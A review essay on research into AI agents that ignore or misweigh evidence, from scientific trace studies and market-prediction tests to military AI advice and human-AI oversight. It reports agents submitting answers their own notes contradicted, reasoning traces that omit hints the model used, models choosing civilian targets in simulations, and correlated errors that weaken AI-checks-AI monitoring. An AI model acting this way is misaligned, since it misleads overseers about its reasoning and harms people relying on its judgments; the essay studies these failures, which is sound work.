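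Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026, *scBench-Long*) swapped two labels describing how cells had been collected, to see whether agents would check the labels against the data. Many models either changed their result back to the expected biology or followed the data only partly. The paper doesn't report how many.

Clearer instructions may prevent much of this. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three newer models short texts about people who shared the names of 995 public figures. They instructed the models to use only the text and let them answer that it was impossible to tell. When the text contradicted a fact a model had learned in training, for example by describing someone with a famous name as a plumber in Winnipeg, no model ever answered with the learned fact. This was an easier test than the altered gene files, because two people can share a name, so the text need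 not be wrong.

When the text didn't mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17% of cases, while the other two models never did. A warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised Luna's rate to about 26%. A reminder that the person was not the celebrity reduced it to zero.

### Acting on invented market data

An agent can also act on too little evidence without having any established belief to defend. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give the client a prediction with a probability, search the web for information available that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted every prediction as a commitment. Across 40 cases, commitment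 rose with the amount of relevant-looking data:

| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

In a separate experiment on 24 events, Aggarwal replaced true figures with figures for the same asset from another date. The models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel and 37.6% with a full, true panel. The rate was 38.3% when the indicators were false and 36.8% when every number was false.

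Three Claude models account for most of the increase. Together they committed in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and 40.3% with the full panel, whether it was entirely true or entirely false. Four models never committed on any of these panels, although one mostly produced unreadable output. Three others committed at least 88% of the time on every panel.

Many of these commitments were mild. In the 40-case experiment, the stated probabilities were on average 7.7 points away from 50% with the full panel, compared with 4.7 points for the question alone. If only predictions at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Still, the predictions were less accurate than answering 50% every time. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), was 0.281, compared with 0.250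 for answering 50% every time.

Aggarwal's result is evidence of premature commitment, because the models settled on a direction when the evidence justified leaving the question open. They could recognise this when the prompt told them to decide first whether the question was predictable. With the full panel, they then called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and almost never made a prediction after saying so. This instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

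The models received no contrary evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that they resist it. They had made no earlier prediction, and the false panels looked genuine, so the models had no reason to treat those panels differently from true ones. When the panel visibly belonged to another asset, the models almost stopped committing to predictions. To test for resistance, a researcher would have to let a model make its prediction, reveal that the figures were false and see whether it withdrew the prediction. Aggarwal ended the test at the first decision and left to future work whether such a commitment carries over into an agent's later steps.

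## Observing agents at work: written traces and hidden states

Researchers designed the experiments described so far to provoke a particular error, for example by swapping the values of two genes. Others have let agents do technical work and then searched a record of every step for errors, looking either at the text the agents wrote or at the numbers the model computed while writing it.

### Turning a trace into a graph

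In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In some domains the agent follows a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others it must discover something hidden, such as which metal ions are in a solution, which molecule produced a set of spectra or how a network of resistors is wired. Planning the synthesis of a molecule falls in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each run in two scaffolds, ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning before each tool call, and one that only handles the tool calls.

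To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers took 626 of the ReAct traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label them in two passes:

1. *Steps.* Claude marked each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, a commitment or a final answer, and quoted the words that justified the label.
2. *Links.* Claude drew arrows between steps: from a hypothesis to a test of it, from the test to its result, from the result to any judgment or hypothesis it informed or contradicted, and from a hypothesis to its revised version.

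A program then searched each graph for patterns. If no arrow leads from a result to a later judgment or hypothesis, the agent ignored that evidence. If no arrow leads from any hypothesis to a revised version, the agent never updated its beliefs.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and asked a tool for structures with the formula C18H14O2. The tool returned 20 candidates, including the correct one. The agent wrote that it would work out which of them matched the spectra. It then said it would focus on the listed candidates with a methyl ester group, simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, and made several similar guesses. Claude, as labeller, drew no arrow from the list to any later step. The agent did mention the list, but the molecule it simulated has the formula C16H12O2 and so can't have been on it.

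The agent in that trace wasted good evidence without clinging to any one answer. In another trace, the same model came closer to locking on. It proposed a molecule with an isopropyl group, whose two methyl groups should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noticed, wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", and then submitted that molecule as its final answer because simulations "can have errors". Simulation error can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but it can't explain this mismatch, because an isopropyl group always has those six hydrogens.

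### What the percentages count

The agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and stated a hypothesis they never tested in 53%. In 71% of traces they never updated their beliefs, and in 26% they revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it. They ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82% of traces), less often in synthesis planning (66%) and least often in tasks where they had to discover something hidden (60%).

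These are shares of traces, not of pieces of evidence. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes the 68% as tasks in which agents ignored evidence at least once. If a trace contains 20 tool results and the agent independently overlooks each one 5.5% of the time, it will overlook at least one in 68% of traces. An agent that runs more tests also has more chances to be counted. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful model and the one that made the most tool calls, had the highest rate of ignored evidence:

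| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated its beliefs | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Committed to a hypothesis before testing it | 5% | 10% | 11% |

The labelling rules probably inflate the figure for procedural tasks. Claude had to label every tool result as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file had been saved. An agent has no reason to mention such a message again, and agents did well on many of these tasks.

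An agent also had nothing to revise if its first hypothesis was right or it was following a set procedure. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. It is fairer to compare the share of traces with a revision after refutation to the share with an unresolved contradiction. These are 41% and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 21% and 24% for GPT-4o. One trace can contain both, so the figures don't give an exact rate of revision, but they suggest that agents often revised their hypotheses when evidence contradicted them. But N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, made the stronger claim to Science News that even with clear contrary evidence the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

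The figures are also somewhat doubtful. The paper's appendix contains the rates in the table, but its text gives different rates for the same patterns, including revision after refutation in only 4% of Claude's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces as well as those of other models, so the researchers asked three experts to review its labels on 25 traces. The experts agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. But they approved nearly every label, and at such high approval rates they would agree with one another about 92% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that a low kappa is hard to avoid when nearly all the labels are right, so it doesn't show that the labels were bad.

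The larger problem is that ignored evidence shows up in the graph as a missing arrow, and reviewers who check the existing arrows can easily overlook one that should be there. Claude was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and it read the messages 20 at a time, so it could have missed cases where an agent used a result much later.

Nobody labelled human chemists' working notes in the same way, so the study can't show that agents ignore evidence more than people do. The models are also old now. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

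### Scaffolds and borrowed steps

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determined whether an agent succeeded. The language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained. The task and its breadth accounted for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning, but their data don't support so broad a claim, because they compared only two simple scaffolds and labelled the traces of just one. A more elaborate scaffold, which kept a list of possible rules, helped in the blicket games.

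In another set of trials, the researchers copied steps from an earlier run into a new agent's context and repeated the tool calls, so that the agent carried on as if the work were its own. One or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate for predicting the properties of materials. Early steps didn't help with identifying molecules or ions or with planning syntheses. Success on those tasks rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps, when the earlier run had already completed most of the task.

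The trials with failed runs are more direct evidence on whether agents lock onto an expected scenario. Agents that took over a failed attempt to identify molecules or ions just before it ended succeeded at most 12% of the time. The researchers conclude that mistaken reasoning strongly anchors an agent. It may, but in the ion task, repeating the failed run's tests also uses up the sample, so the new agent has less left to test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some agents the earlier test results without the reasoning.

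### When researchers know what the evidence meant

A labeller who reads a trace has to guess which results should have changed the agent's conclusion. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by using 60 artificial organisms. Each has 20 genes in a hidden network, three external signals and three measurable traits. The fault is either one gene stuck at high or low activity or one signal that is permanently on. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and observe the traits. It then names the fault and proposes a treatment. Because the researchers know the network, they can calculate how any experiment would have turned out under any fault.

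Agents were better at restoring the organisms' traits than at identifying the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the right fault in only 55% of them. Changing a gene further down the network can restore the traits without correcting the cause.

For 43 organisms, the initial symptoms fitted at least one wrong fault that the available experiments could rule out. In 91% of sessions on these organisms, the agent ran at least one experiment whose result separated the true fault from a rival, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. Agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing such a result, so it didn't come too late to use. Ruling out one rival may still leave others, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't always mean the agent ignored decisive evidence.

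One session looks like a clear case of belief persistence. The agent suspected a fault in a gene called G008 and tested for it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than the suspected one. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then concluded that the fault was in G008.

To find out why this happens, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the experimental log of a finished session, almost always one by Opus 4.6, and varied the help that came with it:

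| Help supplied with the log | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The two possible faults only | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long log, and they nearly always dropped a hypothesis when they could see that its prediction had failed. But they struggled to work out what each hypothesis predicted or, in terms of Bayes' rule, how likely a result was under each hypothesis. An agent that can't work out what a fault in G008 would do can't tell that three results count against that hypothesis. This looks the same as stubbornness in the trace, but telling the agent to keep an open mind would not help.

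The models reading these logs had made no earlier diagnosis themselves, and many still got the answer wrong, so a fixed expectation can't be the whole explanation. When two faults would produce nearly the same result, the models recognised only 30% to 53% of the time that the result was uninformative, and in 5 to 13 of 43 cases they made the opposite mistake of changing their hypothesis without good reason.

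### What a written trace leaves out

The text an agent writes leaves out some of what the model computed. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time. An agent could therefore use a tool result without mentioning it, and a labeller would count the result as ignored. An agent could also discuss a result at length without being influenced by it.

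*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it was still reasoning. On easy questions, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On hard questions, the answer became clear in the activations and the text at about the same rate. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a model's internal state on hard problems, where investigators most need it.

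The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that the text reflects reasoning at all. In a lecture reported by Science News, he compared it to the noises of effort a client makes on the phone to a fitness trainer without doing a single crunch. He points out that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach correct answers. This is a good reason not to treat a trace as a transcript of thought, but a trace does reliably record an agent's tool calls, which are real actions.

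*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds on that distinction by counting only the result of an executed action as support for, or refutation of, something the agent wrote. Its scoring also divides by the number of opportunities, which avoids a weakness of the 26% figure. One score is the share of contradicted research ideas that the agent went on to repair or explain. On tasks in which agents trained language models, it was 43% for GPT-5.6, 56% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for GLM-5.2. The agents may have simply dropped some of the other ideas, which earns no credit even though it may be the right response.

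Claude Opus 5 received no score on this measure because its records contained too few contradicted ideas. It scored 8% on a second measure, which tracks whether experiments answered questions the agent had written down. The other five models scored between 29% and 51%. Shi and colleagues explain that models score low on the second measure when their records omit their reasoning, so Opus 5 may have reasoned as carefully as the others but recorded less of its reasoning.

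### Making an agent record its beliefs

If traces are hard to read, a scaffold can require the agent to keep a better record. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose such a scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. It doesn't tell a model how to choose tests, as the Think-in-Opposites prompt does, but sets rules for recording beliefs:

- The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a reason for it.
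- The probability can change only when the agent attaches a piece of evidence and certifies that the result is trustworthy.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above, and as refuted only at 20% or below. It can shelve one it can't test further, giving a reason.
- Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.

In the test tasks, an agent had to work out which crystal structures a simulation program prefers for a family of compounds, and why. The agent first gave one hypothesis a 35% probability, then lowered it to 16% after seeing a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, this means it treated the evidence as about 2.8 times more likely if the hypothesis was false than if it was true. A reviewer can ask whether that ratio was reasonable, which would be almost impossible with an ordinary trace.

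The researchers compared this agent with one that made and revised plans, using GPT-5.5 for both and running each three times. For the planning agent, 83% of the steps they classified were tests and none were belief updates. With the protocol, 78% of the moves that followed a new piece of evidence were belief updates. This contrast is partly due to the design, because only one agent had a tool for recording a belief. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not measure whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

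The agent's recorded beliefs moved in both directions. On one task, a hypothesis rose from 45% to 83%, and a plausible textbook explanation fell from 50% to 14%. But every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. The agent may have assigned high probabilities only when they were warranted, or it may not have tested its favourites hard enough, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, already above the threshold for support.

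The agent also judges its own evidence and states its own probabilities. If Kumaran is right, those probabilities may reflect the agent's readiness to commit more than its correctness. The protocol needs a capable model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and never attached a result to any of them.

### Similar hidden states in repeated runs

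Some researchers look beyond the text to the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes each word fragment. The next word depends on these numbers. In Llama-3.1-70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. Few have an obvious meaning on their own, but researchers can compare the lists from different runs.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had a Llama agent answer each of 100 questions ten times, searching for documents as it went. Some randomness in the choice of words made the runs differ. Mehta took the hidden state at the end of the agent's fourth step and calculated how alike the runs were:

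similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| × |hⱼ|)

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers from run i. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |hᵢ| is the square root of hᵢ · hᵢ. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Ten runs make 45 pairs.

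Mehta then compared similarity with how much the number of steps varied across a question's ten runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The correlation was −0.35, so questions with more similar hidden states at step four tended to have runs of more even length. Similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences in variability. The correlation was −0.65 in Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 in the smaller Phi-3.

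Two further results weaken the idea that the measure detects an agent making up its mind:

- The correlation came entirely from the easy questions, where it was −0.57. On hard questions it was −0.02.
- Once Mehta controlled for the full text of the documents that the runs had retrieved, the correlation became 0.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Similarity between the documents predicted variability better than the hidden states did.

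The simplest explanation is that runs finding the same documents end up in similar states and take a similar number of steps. Replaying fixed documents while letting the reasoning vary would test this, but Mehta leaves this test for future work.

The measure also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among hard questions, average similarity was 0.903 for those the agent usually got right and 0.935 for those it consistently got wrong. The gap could be chance, but the groups are too small to rule out a real difference.

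Despite its title, the revised paper claims to detect stability, not premature commitment. Mehta writes that commitment is premature only if an agent settles before gathering or using evidence that would change its course. Mehta adds that the experiments did not directly show an agent rejecting a correction. An agent that had read everything relevant and settled on the right answer would look just as stable. Zhang and Li's evidence-grounded accuracy is a closer test of locking on, because it requires the answer to change when the data change.

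Mehta also tried to cause commitment by adding an instruction at step three to settle on a strategy. The runs were 28% less variable than with neutral text of the same length and 15% less variable than with the ordinary agent, but the second difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy didn't change significantly. The neutral text made the hidden states more alike but the runs slightly more variable, so similar states don't always mean steadier behaviour.

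### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

An agent can also understand its situation and still act wrongly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small maze drawn in text. The agent, running gpt-oss-20b, has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every move it sees the whole map, reasons in writing and chooses left, right, up or down.

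To find when the agent settled on a move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per move and forced it to choose. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changed again. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a similar method to locate commitment in reasoning models. In the maze, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the text contained a clear decision, it nearly always appeared after the commitment point, typically by more than 500 word fragments. Commitment was not sudden, as the model's preference switched six times on average before it settled. Settling halfway isn't premature in itself, because the map doesn't change while the model reasons.

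Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings at intermediate points, for example whether there was a wall to its left. If registering such facts caused the preferred move to change, the answers should have changed too. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of the answers changed in only 14 of those cases. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers put these questions in separate queries, so the model may have worked out the answers only when asked.

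To measure the mismatch between belief and action, the researchers used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move, given the belief − expected value of the move made, given the belief

In the worked example, going up has an expected value of 3.95 and going right 2.47, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48. The gap is zero if the agent chooses the best action given its belief, even if that belief is false.

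Across 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose without reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning therefore seems to bring actions closer to beliefs, but both estimates are rough. After reasoning, the probes identified the exact position only 13% of the time in situations they hadn't been trained on, and the inferred values predicted 45% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for guessing.

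The results were clearer when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to double-check and saying that its second choice was the correct move. If the model gave less than a 70% probability to the move it would eventually make, it switched every time. Even at 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases. This model was far from locked on. It gave way too easily to a sentence that contained no new fact about the maze, as Gemma did when an imaginary adviser disagreed.

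In another test, the researchers showed the model the map for one move followed by reasoning from a different move, where the agent had chosen another direction. The model gave 60% to 67% probability to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to the one it had originally chosen for that map. Telling it to disregard the reasoning changed its choice in 5.8% of cases. Text already in the context outweighed the map, as an early diagnosis might on a longer task. But the model was small and had to answer at once, with no chance to check the map again. The test also shows that written reasoning affects what a model does, even if it doesn't fully explain how the model decides.

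## Military officers who receive AI advice

In most military uses announced so far, a model supplies information and an officer decides. A false expectation in the model then does harm only if the officer shares it or fails to notice it. The officer may instead have the false expectation, and the model may have a chance to correct it.

### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a group of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, credits Palantir, whose software underpins the existing Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. Lisbeth Perez of the trade publication MeriTalk reports that the agents will first be used for military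 decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that they will also recommend courses of action.

More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a case in which 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Agents are newer, and many of their real applications were still experimental as of April 2026, according to *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026).

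Officials promise that the Agent Network will not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. They also promise rigorous testing, but the announcement gives no details of it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the project says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

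A commander can make every decision and still depend on an agent's reading of the evidence, as the captain of the Vincennes depended on his crew's altitude reports. An article from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that how an AI system ranks and frames information partly determines the decision, especially when time to reflect is short. If an agent expects an attack and never opens a file that would contradict it, the commander may receive three well-argued options without learning that the file exists.

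### Cadets and an AI adviser

Psychologists describe two ways of misusing such advice, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It includes acting on wrong advice (an error of commission) and failing to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when there is evidence that the system is more reliable.

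Kahn and colleagues tested for both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the picture obscured. Each round with advice had three steps:

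1. The participant identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. An adviser gave an identification. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

Participants received no advice in some rounds, which served as a control. The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

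| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (share of all these rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right (share of all these rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row understates how often wrong advice misled people, because it also counts rounds in which the AI was right. The third row covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience with it. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's on both measures. The 95% interval was 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

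The last row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, probably doesn't measure rejection. They write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figures come from 516 rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so there should be about 236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524, easier rounds with AI advice. The 516 therefore seem to include nearly all of those rounds, even ones in which the participant was already right and had nothing to change. The AI was right about half the time, so the 44% would mean that cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Since they scored 77% in practice, most of those cadets had probably just agreed with the AI. We can't tell from this figure how often participants with a wrong first answer refused a correction, which is what matters if the model is supposed to correct the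 officer's expectation.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues caution that they can't prove this is why the cadets did better. The groups also differed in other ways. Many more people had used chatbots by 2025 than in 2022, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public group. A score of 52% on a choice between two answers is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have more reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

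The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still undergoing testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response was sensible, since a tested adviser is normally more reliable. They couldn't have known that both kinds of adviser were right equally often in the experiment, which meant that being more cautious about the less tested one didn't help them.

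Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not reveal errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. That is a serious gap for a system like the Agent Network, whose agents may mislead a commander by leaving something out. The evidence also stayed the same throughout each round, so the experiment shows whether people change their minds when an adviser disagrees, but not whether they notice when new data contradict both them and the adviser.

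*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they showed strong algorithm aversion (distrust of the AI's advice), especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Officers should demand more certainty when a mistake would kill more civilians, so hesitating over such a strike isn't necessarily a bias.

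Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, although the correct information from Aegis was altitude and transponder data, which the crew still had to interpret. They warn that even when individuals judge advice well, commanders can write procedures instructing everyone to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

### Language models in military simulations

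The advice in the West Point experiment didn't come from a working language model. Researchers have put language models into military scenarios, but mostly to measure other things.

In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), models directed a team of agents defending an area against drones and had to judge from pictures which drones were hostile. The paper includes each model's reasoning about three civilian drones. Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified two of them as hostile, and Claude Haiku 4.5 misidentified one. Gemini justified one of its mistakes by citing the drone's "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards". Many civilian drones look like that, so the feature was about as uninformative as the arches on the hospital in Afghanistan. Claude correctly judged the same drone harmless, citing its camera housing. Nothing in these identification errors indicates that the models had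 expected an attack and held to that view despite later evidence.

Crisis simulations change as they run. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier one in which eight agents, each representing a country, responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions. All the models escalated at first. But an agent that arms itself because a rival has done so may be judging the rival correctly, and the simulation has no hidden fact to check that judgment against. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measured how often models chose civilian targets in a simulated conflict, and found that all of them did. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models' choices changed when researchers repeated a question, reordered the options or added a framing sentence.

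None of these experiments directly tests how a model responds to contrary evidence. A direct test would give a model a reason to expect an attack, then data showing that the aircraft is harmless, and compare its answer with that of a model given only the data.

A conventional program provides a closer parallel. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) tested software that sorts aircraft into categories such as hostile and non-hostile. A decision tree, which applies a series of simple rules, was right 93% of the time. When the researchers combined its outputs over time using Dempster–Shafer theory, a standard method for merging evidence, accuracy fell to 85%. They attribute the drop to "overcommitment to early evidence". With this method, once one reading completely rules out a category, no later reading can restore it. The program failed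 in roughly the way that Arkin hoped machines could avoid, even though it had no fear or fatigue. Engineers could inspect and replace the formula at fault, which is harder to do with a language model.

### When a second opinion helps

Suppose an officer and a model each miss 10% of the contradictions in a set of reports, and that it is enough for one of them to notice. Then

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has missed

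Suppose two judges each miss 10% of contradictions. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the contradictions that the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If they miss contradictions because of an expectation created by the same briefing, the second may miss everything the first did. Together they would then miss up to 10%, which is no better than one judge alone. The 10% is an assumed figure, not a measured rate for officers or models.

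Real pairs usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If both judges miss a share p, and φ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both miss = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured this correlation on questions about matters such as deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. With the invented 10% miss rate, those correlations would give these results:

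| Errors of the two judges | Contradictions both would miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% |
| Correlated at 0.41 (person and model) | 4.7% |
| Correlated at 0.60 (two models) | 6.4% |
| Identical | 10.0% |

Based on these figures, a person is a better check on a model than another model is, but a much weaker check than if the person's errors were independent of the model's. The correlations may differ for radar tracks or intelligence reports.

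Once someone notices the contradiction, someone must decide who is right. In the same study, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. At least one side was right on about 78%, but choosing between the two answers was, overall, only a little more accurate than the better source alone. A rule that either judge can stop an attack avoids this choice but adds false alarms. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of sound decisions, independently of the other, at least one will object to 19% of them.

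Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, so better models may not be better checks on one another.

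People and models can also make the same error without having seen the same briefing, because models learn from what people have written. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the forecasting biases of language models and those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. An officer might expect an attack because similar warnings preceded earlier attacks, and then ask a model trained on accounts of those attacks. If the model agreed, its answer would feel like independent support, even though the officer and the model had learned from the same events.

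Suppose an officer gives an attack a 20% probability, then reads a report that is four times as likely if an attack is coming. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to 50%. The officer then consults a model, which has read only the same report and also rates it as four times as likely if an attack is coming. The model's answer adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 50%, but an officer who treats it as a second report multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this double counting correlation neglect and shows mathematically that it can make decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, even when the AI's signal is informative. A later analysis, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), similarly concludes that whether a person gains from AI help depends on the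 AI's accuracy, how far its evidence overlaps with theirs, and how they combine the two.

AI help doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In a cancer diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 75.6% of the time. Participants who had AI help during the task but not in training were right 75.5% of the time individually and 82.6% by majority vote. Their remaining errors were more varied, so the vote came closer to the 84.9% that independent errors would have produced.

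An officer and a model can keep their errors more independent by recording their readings before either sees the other's. The West Point participants gave their own answers first. But a first answer can itself become an expectation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes people who seemed to override correct AI suggestions on long texts because they had already formed a strong opinion. A model may instead change its answer too easily, as Gemma did when its earlier answer was hidden.

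The model could also interpret the sensor data without seeing the warning of an attack, since a briefing can change what a model reports, as it did in the code reviews. The warning is still evidence, so the officer should take it into account, but only once. The model would then be most useful if it reported how well the data fit each explanation, including the harmless one, and left the officer to judge the overall probability. But withholding the warning can't remove expectations the model acquired in training.

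The officer also has to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The 10% miss rate in the example is therefore unlikely to stay fixed. As a model improves, it will miss fewer contradictions, but the officer may catch a smaller share of those it misses.
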